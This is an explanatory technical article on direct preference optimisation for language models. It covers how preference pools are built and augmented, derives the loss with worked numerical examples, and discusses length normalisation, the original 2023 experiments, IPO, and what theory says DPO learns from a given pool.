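# Direct preference optimisation and how augmented preference pools change what it teaches

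## Preference pairs and where they come from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one labelled chosen and the worse one labelled rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a more direct way to achieve what developers had until then achieved through reinforcement learning.

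The preference pool is the full set of pairs from which DPO draws its training batches. It is DPO's only source of information about what makes a response good, so its contents largely determine what the model learns. Developers usually add pairs from another source, creating an augmented pool. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) count data as one of four branches of DPO research, alongside the learning framework, the constraint and the properties of the trained model. Data may be the most important branch. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) considers the choice among DPO's many variants far less important than the starting model and the data.

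### Post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of the base model Llama 3.1 405B, which receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model further, a stage called post-training, to produce Tülu 3 405B, which answers in two sentences and stops.

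Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. Preference training, which includes DPO, then uses comparisons between answers. Lambert says it mainly changes style and qualities that are hard to write down, with a smaller gain in ability. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and receives a reward for correct ones. Tülu 3 followed this order. Recipes have since diverged, with reinforcement learning taking a growing share of the computation and several developers now finishing by distilling a group of specialist models into one. DPO is still widely used because it is simple and takes little compute.

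### The route that DPO shortens

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers have the SFT model write two responses to each prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train a reward model on these choices. This is typically a language model with an extra layer on top that turns a prompt and a response into a single numerical score.

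To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden strength and treats each choice as a noisy reading of it. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A score difference of 1 gives the stronger response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. Scores of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore do not show that the first response was better. The model also implies that honest labels will often favour the weaker response, which should win 27 of every 100 comparisons when the difference is 1.

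The reward model learns by minimising −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), averaged over the pairs. A pair that it ranks correctly by one point costs 0.31, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point costs 1.31. After that comes the reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

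average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the average log ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, taken over responses that the policy writes. It penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as before loses 0.23 points of reward. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

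Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, count four models in RLHF: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates future reward during training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. In RLHF, the preference pairs train the reward model, which then scores new responses that nobody has compared. Standard DPO trains the policy on the stored pairs themselves and generates no new responses, so the policy learns only from comparisons already in the pool.

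### One prompt on its way into a pool

UltraFeedback is a pool of about 64,000 prompts with model-written responses and scores from GPT-4, and many later experiments start from it. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew the prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from 17, ranging from the small Pythia-12B to GPT-4, to write one response each. The models that write a pool's responses are called its generators. GPT-4 then acted as the judge, reading all four responses together and scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

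Suppose the four average scores for one prompt are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0. Lambert describes a common way to make a DPO pair, which is to take the top response as chosen and draw the rejected one at random from the rest. The quality gap between the two is then 0.5, 1.25 or 2.5 points. The ordinary DPO loss doesn't use the size of this gap. It takes only the prompt and the two responses, marked as chosen and rejected, so it treats a small gap the same way as a large one. The chosen response can also be incorrect, because if all four models get the facts wrong, the highest-scoring answer is still chosen.

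Human labels are produced the same way, with a person as the judge. Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), consists of crowdworkers' choices between two model responses. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic gathered the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and for the second set asked workers to write prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. The chosen response is the more helpful one in the first set and the less harmful one in the second. If a developer shuffles the two sets together, the labels no longer show which standard applied.

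A pool can mostly be described by who wrote the two responses in each pair and who ranked them. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) classify pools this way and build examples from UltraFeedback's prompts. In one, a single model wrote five responses and a reward model picked the pair with the largest difference in score. In another, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each wrote one response and the reward model chose between them. For a third, they kept the same two responses but always labelled Gemma's as chosen, because they considered Gemma the stronger model. The reward model had chosen Gemma's response in only about 70% of pairs, so the fixed rule reversed the labels on roughly 30%.

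| Pool | Who wrote the responses | Who ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPO recipe (Rafailov and colleagues) | The starting model, both responses | People |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | Four models drawn from 17 | GPT-4 |
| Same source (Huang and Goyal) | One model, sampled five times | A reward model |
| Fixed preference (Huang and Goyal) | A stronger and a weaker model | Nobody; the label follows the writer |

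The last row is close to what later work calls delta learning, in which a stronger model supplies every chosen response, a weaker one supplies every rejected response, and no judge takes part. The original recipe also illustrates the distinction between on-policy pairs, in which the model in training wrote one or both responses, and off-policy pairs, in which it wrote neither. The Tülu 3 preference mix uses an expanded version of the UltraFeedback method and includes some on-policy responses alongside responses from other models.

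Cost explains much of the shift from human to machine judges. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, and machine labels are the reverse. The bias in machine labels is a drawback in a pool of many thousands of pairs, because it persists while random errors partly cancel.

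### Ways to augment a pool

Developers augment pools in four main ways, often several at once.

- They write new responses to old prompts. Huang and Goyal kept UltraFeedback's prompts and sampled fresh responses from newer models.
- They add new prompts. A request for a poem about a goldfish can gain the condition that every sentence start with "g"; a response written with the condition in view becomes the chosen one, and a response written without it the rejected one.
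- They relabel or reverse existing pairs. Anthropic had a language model choose again between responses from an earlier dataset, this time by a written principle, and a developer who wants shorter answers could swap the labels wherever the longer response had won.
- They merge datasets. Cui and colleagues combined UltraFeedback with three sets of human comparisons to train a reward model.

After that merger, the reward model's accuracy rose by four to seven percentage points on held-out human comparisons from the three added sources. On WebGPT, a fourth set that had contributed no training data, it rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. This suggests that gains from a merger may be limited to tests that resemble the added data, though the result is only a caution for DPO because it comes from a reward model rather than a policy trained with DPO.

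### The measures

Four benchmarks recur in experiments on preference pools.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how well a model does in open-ended conversation. The model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. However, the judge tends to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be as detailed as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recompute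 the win rate. The length-controlled win rates for the concise and detailed versions were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The judge has other biases besides length. Lambert notes that GPT-4 also favours text like its own. When a model is trained on GPT-4's labels and then judged by GPT-4, its win rate partly measures how well it has learned the labeller's preferences. Win rates from different papers may also not be comparable, since some papers use a cheaper judge, as Huang and Goyal did with GPT-4o-mini.

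IFEval checks responses with a program instead of a judge. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote about 500 prompts using 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a keyword that must appear three times. Prompt-level scores count a response as correct only if it meets every instruction in the prompt, while instruction-level scores count each instruction separately. Both have a strict version and a loose version that allows for stray formatting or an opening line. Papers often average these four scores, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) does. In that paper's experiments on SFT data, selecting a smaller, better subset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on all the data did best. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026),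 newer tests such as FollowBench and IFBench use more varied and more complex constraints.

GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, scored by the share of final answers that are correct. The strongest models have long scored too high for it to distinguish between them, but it can still distinguish between small ones. In experiments on preference data, it is mostly used to check whether training for better conversation has made a model worse at arithmetic.

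TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions when a question invites them. Cui and colleagues included all of its questions in UltraFeedback and gave GPT-4 the benchmark's reference answers to help it judge the responses. A higher TruthfulQA score after training on UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence of greater truthfulness, unless the experimenters first removed those prompts.

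Small differences on any of these tests are weak evidence of a real change. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their post-training benchmarks even with the set-up held constant, so a one-point gain from a single training run could easily be noise.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can prove what minimising the DPO loss does with a given pool, under assumptions that real models meet only in part. Controlled experiments can establish cause. If the prompts, the starting model and the settings stay fixed while the quality of the rejected responses changes, the difference in outcome comes from the rejected responses, at least for that model and that pool. Experiments that enlarge a pool are harder to interpret because extra pairs usually bring extra training steps, and a fair comparison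 must control for those steps. Experiments that change the model that generates the responses are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the change alters quality, style and closeness to the policy together.

Audits of released datasets count duplicates, doubtful labels and differences in length. Because they involve no training, they can show what a model could have learned from a pool but not what any model did learn. Comparisons of selection rules come closest to answering a developer's practical question of which pairs to keep, though the best rule may depend on the reward model that scored the pairs. Some developers also release checkpoints from before and after each training stage, which researchers can use to find the stage at which a behaviour appeared in a full-scale model. Each stage changes many things at once, so tying the behaviour to particular pairs takes further experiments.

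## The DPO loss, derived and worked through

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximise average reward minus the KL penalty. RLHF approaches the best policy by trial and error, but researchers knew an exact formula for that policy before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model. This removes the need for a separate reward model.

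### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of a response y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

maximise the average, over y drawn from π, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

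minimise the average, over y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β.

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β):

πᵣ(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses.

The normalising term Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of πᵣ, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is πᵣ.

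Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 0.1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, Z is 2.79, and the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely response becomes the most likely. At β = 1 the same rewards barely change the probabilities, which become 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

A real prompt has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z, which made the formula hard to use. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

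r(y) = β log(πᵣ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

In the example with β = 0.1, the third response gets 0.097 from the first term and 0.103 from the second, which add up to its reward of 0.2. The second term is 0.103 for the other two responses as well, because Z belongs to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the subtraction removes β log Z. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one,

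P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( β log(πᵣ(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(πᵣ(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ).

The last step puts the policy in training, π, where the unknown optimal policy stood, and fits it to the labels in the way that RLHF fits a reward model. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ),

and DPO minimises its average over the pool. The term β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the implicit reward of a response. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the reward margin, so the loss is simply −log σ(margin).

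Rafailov and colleagues also prove that a reward written as a log-ratio can represent any preferences that a reward function can produce. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions has exactly one member of the form β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. A policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, and training changes how well that reward fits the labels. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this implicit reward. DPO matches RLHF exactly only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them to determine the reward of every response.

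### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻) ].

A training step moves the model's parameters against the gradient. The bracket therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and the factors in front of it set the strength of the push. β is the same for every pair. The weight σ(−margin) is not. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every margin is zero. At a margin of 3 it is 0.05, and the pair has almost stopped contributing. At a margin of −3, where the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round, it is 0.95. (The appendix to the 2023 paper prints the weight with its sign reversed. The main text has it right.)

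Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without the weight by trying unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. On a summarisation task, the resulting model answered forum posts by repeating the word "when" dozens of times. Unlikelihood training keeps lowering the rejected response's probability however small it already is, whereas DPO's weight makes the updates smaller as the margin grows.

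The weight is large whenever the label and the implicit rewards disagree, even when the label is wrong. If the policy has learned from other pairs to rank two responses correctly but a judge has labelled them backwards, the mislabelled pair has a negative margin and gets more weight than similar pairs with correct labels.

### One pair, worked

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logs. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 30%, has a log-probability of about −120.

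Let β be 0.1, and let the reference model's log-probabilities be −120 for the chosen response and −115 for the rejected one. After some training, the policy's are −122 and −130.

- The implicit reward of the chosen response is 0.1 × (−122 + 120) = −0.2.
- The implicit reward of the rejected response is 0.1 × (−130 + 115) = −1.5.
- The reward margin is −0.2 − (−1.5) = 1.3.
- The loss is −log σ(1.3) = 0.241, down from −log σ(0) = 0.693 before training.
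- The weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.214.

The reference model gave the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. The margin still started at zero, because it measures only the change since training began. The policy now gives the chosen response about 3,000 times the probability of the rejected one.

The chosen response has nevertheless become less likely, at about a seventh of its original probability. The loss fell because the rejected response became less likely by a much larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. If the policy had instead raised the chosen response's log-probability to −107 and left the rejected one's at −115, the margin would again be 1.3 and the loss 0.241, even though the first policy moved probability away from both responses to text that nobody compared.

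With the label reversed, the trained policy's margin on this pair would be −1.3, its loss 1.541 and its weight 0.786.

The example also shows how β limits the policy's movement. A margin of 1.3 requires the difference between the two log-probabilities to shift by 13 when β is 0.1, but by only 2.6 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy reach the same margin while staying closer to the reference model.

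### A training run

The run starts from an SFT model, which serves as both the initial policy and the reference model. Ideally this is the model that generated the responses in the pool. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute to imitate the chosen responses, so that the reference model is at least more likely to produce similar text.

The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities for the stored responses are fixed. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Tülu 3 models, describes computing them once before training and saving them, so the reference model takes up no memory during the run. The Tülu 3 developers also processed the chosen and rejected responses one after the other instead of together, which saved more memory, and training losses stayed nearly identical.

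The software combines the pairs from all sources into one list, shuffles it and splits it into batches. For each batch, the policy computes the log-probabilities of the stored responses, the software subtracts the saved reference values and averages the losses, and the optimiser makes one small change to the parameters. The pool for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model held 271,409 pairs. In batches of 128, one pass through it (an epoch) takes about 2,120 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, rose over the first tenth of those steps and then declined. The run took 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

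Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) note in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that results after DPO are sensitive to the learning rate, and that testing each candidate value normally takes a separate run. They reduce the compute needed by tuning only the last block of the network and scaling the result up to the whole network. The scaling rule depends on the numerical precision the software uses to store the parameters, so a learning rate taken from another team's recipe may be wrong even for the same model.

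The best learning rate also depends on the pool. *Tulu 3* gives average scores for the 70-billion-parameter model on two mixes. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, an earlier mix scored 72.74 and the final mix 71.14. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the earlier mix scored 71.17 and the final mix 74.35. An experimenter who tested only the higher rate would have picked the earlier mix, although the final mix had the best score of the four.

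More training can also hurt performance. In an early test on UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 developers started from an SFT model with an average score of 55.7. The score was 57.3 after one epoch of training but 53.4 after three with the same settings. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), performance improves up to a point that differs by task, then declines with further preference training. Its developers therefore varied both the learning rate and the number of pairs, and kept the best checkpoint.

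| Run | β | Learning rate | Batch size | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original default (Rafailov and colleagues) | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | Varied by task |
| Tülu 3 8B (*Tulu 3*) | 5, length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 271,409 |
| Tülu 3 70B (*Tulu 3*) | 5, length-normalised | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 334,302 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (*Olmo 3*) | 5, length-normalised | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 260,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (*Olmo 3*) | 5, length-normalised | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 | 150,000 |

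### The loss on a mixed pool

Suppose a pool of N pairs comes from several sources, with n₁ pairs from the first, n₂ from the second and so on. The total loss is the sum of all the pair losses divided by N. The pairs from the first source contribute n₁ times their own average loss, L₁, to that sum, and the other sources do likewise. So

total loss = (n₁/N) × L₁ + (n₂/N) × L₂ + …

The DPO loss weights each source's average loss by its share of the pairs. In the Tülu 3 8B mix, 36% of the pairs contained responses from other models to prompts reused from SFT, 24% came from prompts with added constraints, 15% came from UltraFeedback, and 4% came from user prompts in the WildChat collection that already contained constraints. A shuffled batch of 128 pairs contains on average 46, 31, 20 and 5 pairs from these sources, respectively. Adding 20,000 pairs to a pool of 60,000 cuts the combined weight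 of the original pairs from 100% to 75%, and including a pair ten times gives it ten times the weight of a pair included once.

The DPO loss for a preference pair takes only four log-probabilities and β as inputs, so it does not account for where the pair came from. It treats a careful human comparison and an automatic label of doubtful quality the same way unless the developer adds a weight. The policy does process the text, though, and can learn stylistic habits or topic choices associated with a particular source.

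Each source's share of the pairs sets its weight in the loss, but its influence on the parameters can diverge from that share during training. If three-quarters of the pairs come from an easy source and have reached a margin of 3, while the other quarter are still at zero, their gradient weights are 0.047 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the shares gives the smaller source 78% of the total weight. (Its actual influence also depends on how strongly each response's probability reacts to a change in the parameters.) A minority source whose labels are hard to fit can therefore dominate later training, whether those labels contain something new or are just noise.

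Sources can also contradict each other. If the same two responses appear many times and one is chosen in 70% of cases, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in its favour. With an even split, the best margin is zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that such pairs hold the policy to the reference model's ratio between the two responses. If a developer merged Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, any similar pairs with opposite labels could cancel in this way.

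### Dividing by length

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes can add up to a large reward in a long response. Suppose the policy raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. At β = 0.1, a chosen response of 400 tokens gains an implicit reward of 0.4 and a rejected response of 100 tokens gains 0.1. The margin of 0.3 comes entirely from the difference in length.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study the problem in DPO. They found that trained models exploited length heavily, and that a length penalty improved win rates by up to 20% when they controlled for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the weakness as structural, because the sum of log-ratios ties the objective to length. It recounts an experiment with beam search, which searches for high-probability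 text by tracking several candidates at once. With more than five candidates, a DPO model's summaries became enormously long. But the same happened with a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the summed loss can't be the whole cause.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, |y|:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − (β/|y⁻|) log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ).

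In the example above, both responses now have the same average change per token, so the margin is zero. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and *Limite 1B* (2026) all used this form with β = 5. This is larger than the original default of 0.1 mostly because the units changed. For a 50-token response, β/|y| is still 0.1. For a 500-token response it is 0.01, so the normalised loss allows long responses to move much further from the reference model in total.

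Papers call both forms DPO, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which form it used. *GAW-PO* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe for its comparison runs but sets β to 0.1 for standard DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the normalised loss on eight open models, seven of them with β = 5, and describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, although the loss in the 2023 paper is not.

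The evidence that length normalisation improves a model is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the early UltraFeedback test for Tülu 3, the best length-normalised run scored 57.3 and standard DPO scored 55.2. But that run lasted one epoch, and the developers report standard DPO only at three. Among the three-epoch runs with the same learning rate, the normalised loss scored between 46.8 and 55.7 depending on β, so standard DPO did about as well as most of them. The test shows that the Tülu 3 developers found good settings for the normalised loss, but not that dividing by length caused the improvement.

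*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its method, which gives some tokens more weight than others, significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers. It also notes that normalising in effect reduces β, so scores may have dropped because the policy was restrained too weakly.

The division corrects only the arithmetic of the loss. If judges prefer the longer response in most pairs, length still predicts the label, and a policy can lower its loss by learning to favour long answers unless the pool is changed to remove that signal.

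### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews from their opening words with positive sentiment. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, giving six pairs per opening. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the experimenters could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. This is the cleanest of the three results because both methods have the same objective and the experimenters could measure it.

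The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's in about 61% of cases, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% and 26%. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4, making the same comparison, chose DPO's 47% of the time when asked simply which summary was better, and 54% when also asked to value concision. The experimenters used the second wording for their main results because GPT-4's choices then agreed better with people's, but DPO's lead is narrow if a change of wording can reverse it.

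The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpful-harmless comparisons, a set of 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 rated DPO's answers above the chosen responses in the test set. DPO also did about as well as a method that needs much more computation, which generates 128 answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The experiment had no proper comparison with PPO because the only available PPO model did no better than the base model.

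These results were evidence that a far simpler method could perform as well as PPO, at least on small models. *Tulu 3* later reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's, and PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. *Tulu 3*'s developers had not fully tuned PPO and said that more effort might have raised its score.

### No fresh responses

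DPO saves that time largely because the policy generates no responses during training. This also lets developers use responses from any model, which makes augmented pools possible.

The drawback is that the feedback doesn't change as the policy does. In reinforcement learning, if the policy starts to ramble or invent sources, the reward model can give that text a lower score. Under DPO, a new fault goes uncorrected unless a stored pair happens to penalise it. The further the policy moves from the models that wrote the pool, the less the stored responses resemble its own. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward. In the worked pair, the loss fell while both responses lost probability to text of unknown quality, so the expected reward need not have risen.

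Several methods put the sampling back. In iterative DPO, for example, the current policy writes new responses and a judge or preference model labels them before another round of DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how the range of responses covered by the sampling policy changes from round to round. Iterative methods generally score higher than a single run on a fixed pool, but fresh sampling may not explain all of the gain. In controlled experiments, Zhang (2026) traced much of it to the separate preference model used in iterative training (*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*). Training such a model first and then distilling its judgments into the policy matched iterative DPO in about 42% less time.

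Most developers still run DPO on a fixed pool. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) say this is because it costs less than on-policy learning, is effective where no program can check the answers, and provides a better starting point for later reinforcement learning.

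## What theory says DPO learns from a given pool

The smallest useful pool has one prompt and two responses, a and b, which appear together in 100 preference pairs. Suppose judges chose a in 80 of the pairs and b in 20. With m for the reward margin of a over b, the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m),

which is lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, or m = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. Since m is β times the change in the log-odds, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by exp(m/β), or 4^(1/β). At β = 1 the multiplier is 4. At β = 0.1 it is 4¹⁰, about a million. Even if the reference model wrote b a thousand times as often as a, the best policy would write a about a thousand times as often as b.

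Suppose a developer then adds 100 model-labelled comparisons of the same two responses to the pool, and a wins only 40 of them. Response a has now won 120 of 200 comparisons, so the best margin drops to ln 1.5 = 0.41, and the multipliers drop to 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. The first 100 labels haven't changed, but at β = 0.1 the best policy favours a about 18,000 times less strongly, because a β this low turns modest changes in win rate into very large changes in the optimum.

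### When one response always wins

If a wins all 100 comparisons, the loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling towards zero as m grows, so no finite margin minimises it. If training went on forever, b would become vanishingly rare compared with a at any value of β, and the KL penalty would have no effect on the final odds.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raise this as their main objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They add that small samples make the problem common. A response that people prefer 80% of the time will win all of its first three comparisons about half the time. Many pools never compare the same two responses more than once, so every observed win rate is 0% or 100%.

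RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a reward model would need an infinite score difference to fit a response that always wins. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

The reply of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the policy's average probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so there is a limit to what the policy can gain by moving further from the reference model. The loss for one pair becomes

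( log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2β) )².

The squared error gives every pair a target. At β = 0.1 the target is a difference of 5 between the two log-ratios, which is a reward margin of 0.5, and the loss is the same for overshooting it as for falling short by the same amount. When the same two responses have several labels, the best margin is the average of the targets. With 80 wins in 100, that is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

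| Wins for a | DPO multiplier, β = 1 | DPO multiplier, β = 0.1 | IPO multiplier, β = 1 | IPO multiplier, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 4 | about 1,000,000 | 1.35 | 20 |
| 120 of 200 | 1.5 | 58 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 100 of 100 | no finite value | no finite value | 1.65 | 148 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison per pair, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on a for every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work, so these experiments establish the mathematical point but give little evidence of how often the problem occurs in real training runs.

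*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, however, that IPO's fixed target, a margin of 0.5 on every pair, is too large for two responses of nearly equal quality and too small for a good response paired with a very bad one. In a pool that mixes sources with small and large quality gaps, IPO with a single label per pair would teach the same strength of preference for both kinds of pair.

### Responses that nobody compared

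We can add a third response, c, that appears in no pair. The reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and a wins 80 of 100 comparisons against b as before. At β = 1, any policy that makes a four times as likely as b has the lowest possible DPO loss. One such policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Another gives them 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95. Both policies have the same loss on the pool, although the second almost always writes a response that no judge has seen.

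IPO doesn't remove this freedom. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through the same case in an appendix and find infinitely many optimal policies. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), real pools almost always have too few comparisons to determine a single optimal policy. IPO then keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep either probability near its original value.

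Comparing c with b can also fix c's place relative to a. If b beats c in 75 of 100 pairs, the best margin of b over c is ln 3, so the margin of a over c must be ln 4 + ln 3 = ln 12, though nobody compared a with c. But if the pairs a developer adds compare c only with a new response d, the pool contains two separate rankings with no comparison linking them, however many pairs are added.

The indirect route also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. No set of scores fits all three rates, so DPO's optimum is a compromise that depends on how many pairs of each kind the pool holds. With 100 of each, a wins 120 comparisons in total and b wins 130, and the optimum ranks b first. If the number of comparisons between a and b rises to 300 and all the win rates stay the same, the optimum ranks a first.

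Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, for any number of responses above two, some sets of preferences have a clear best response that IPO can rank anywhere except last, depending on which responses the developer sampled for comparison. The problem disappears if preferences grow steadily stronger down the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a beats c less often than b does.

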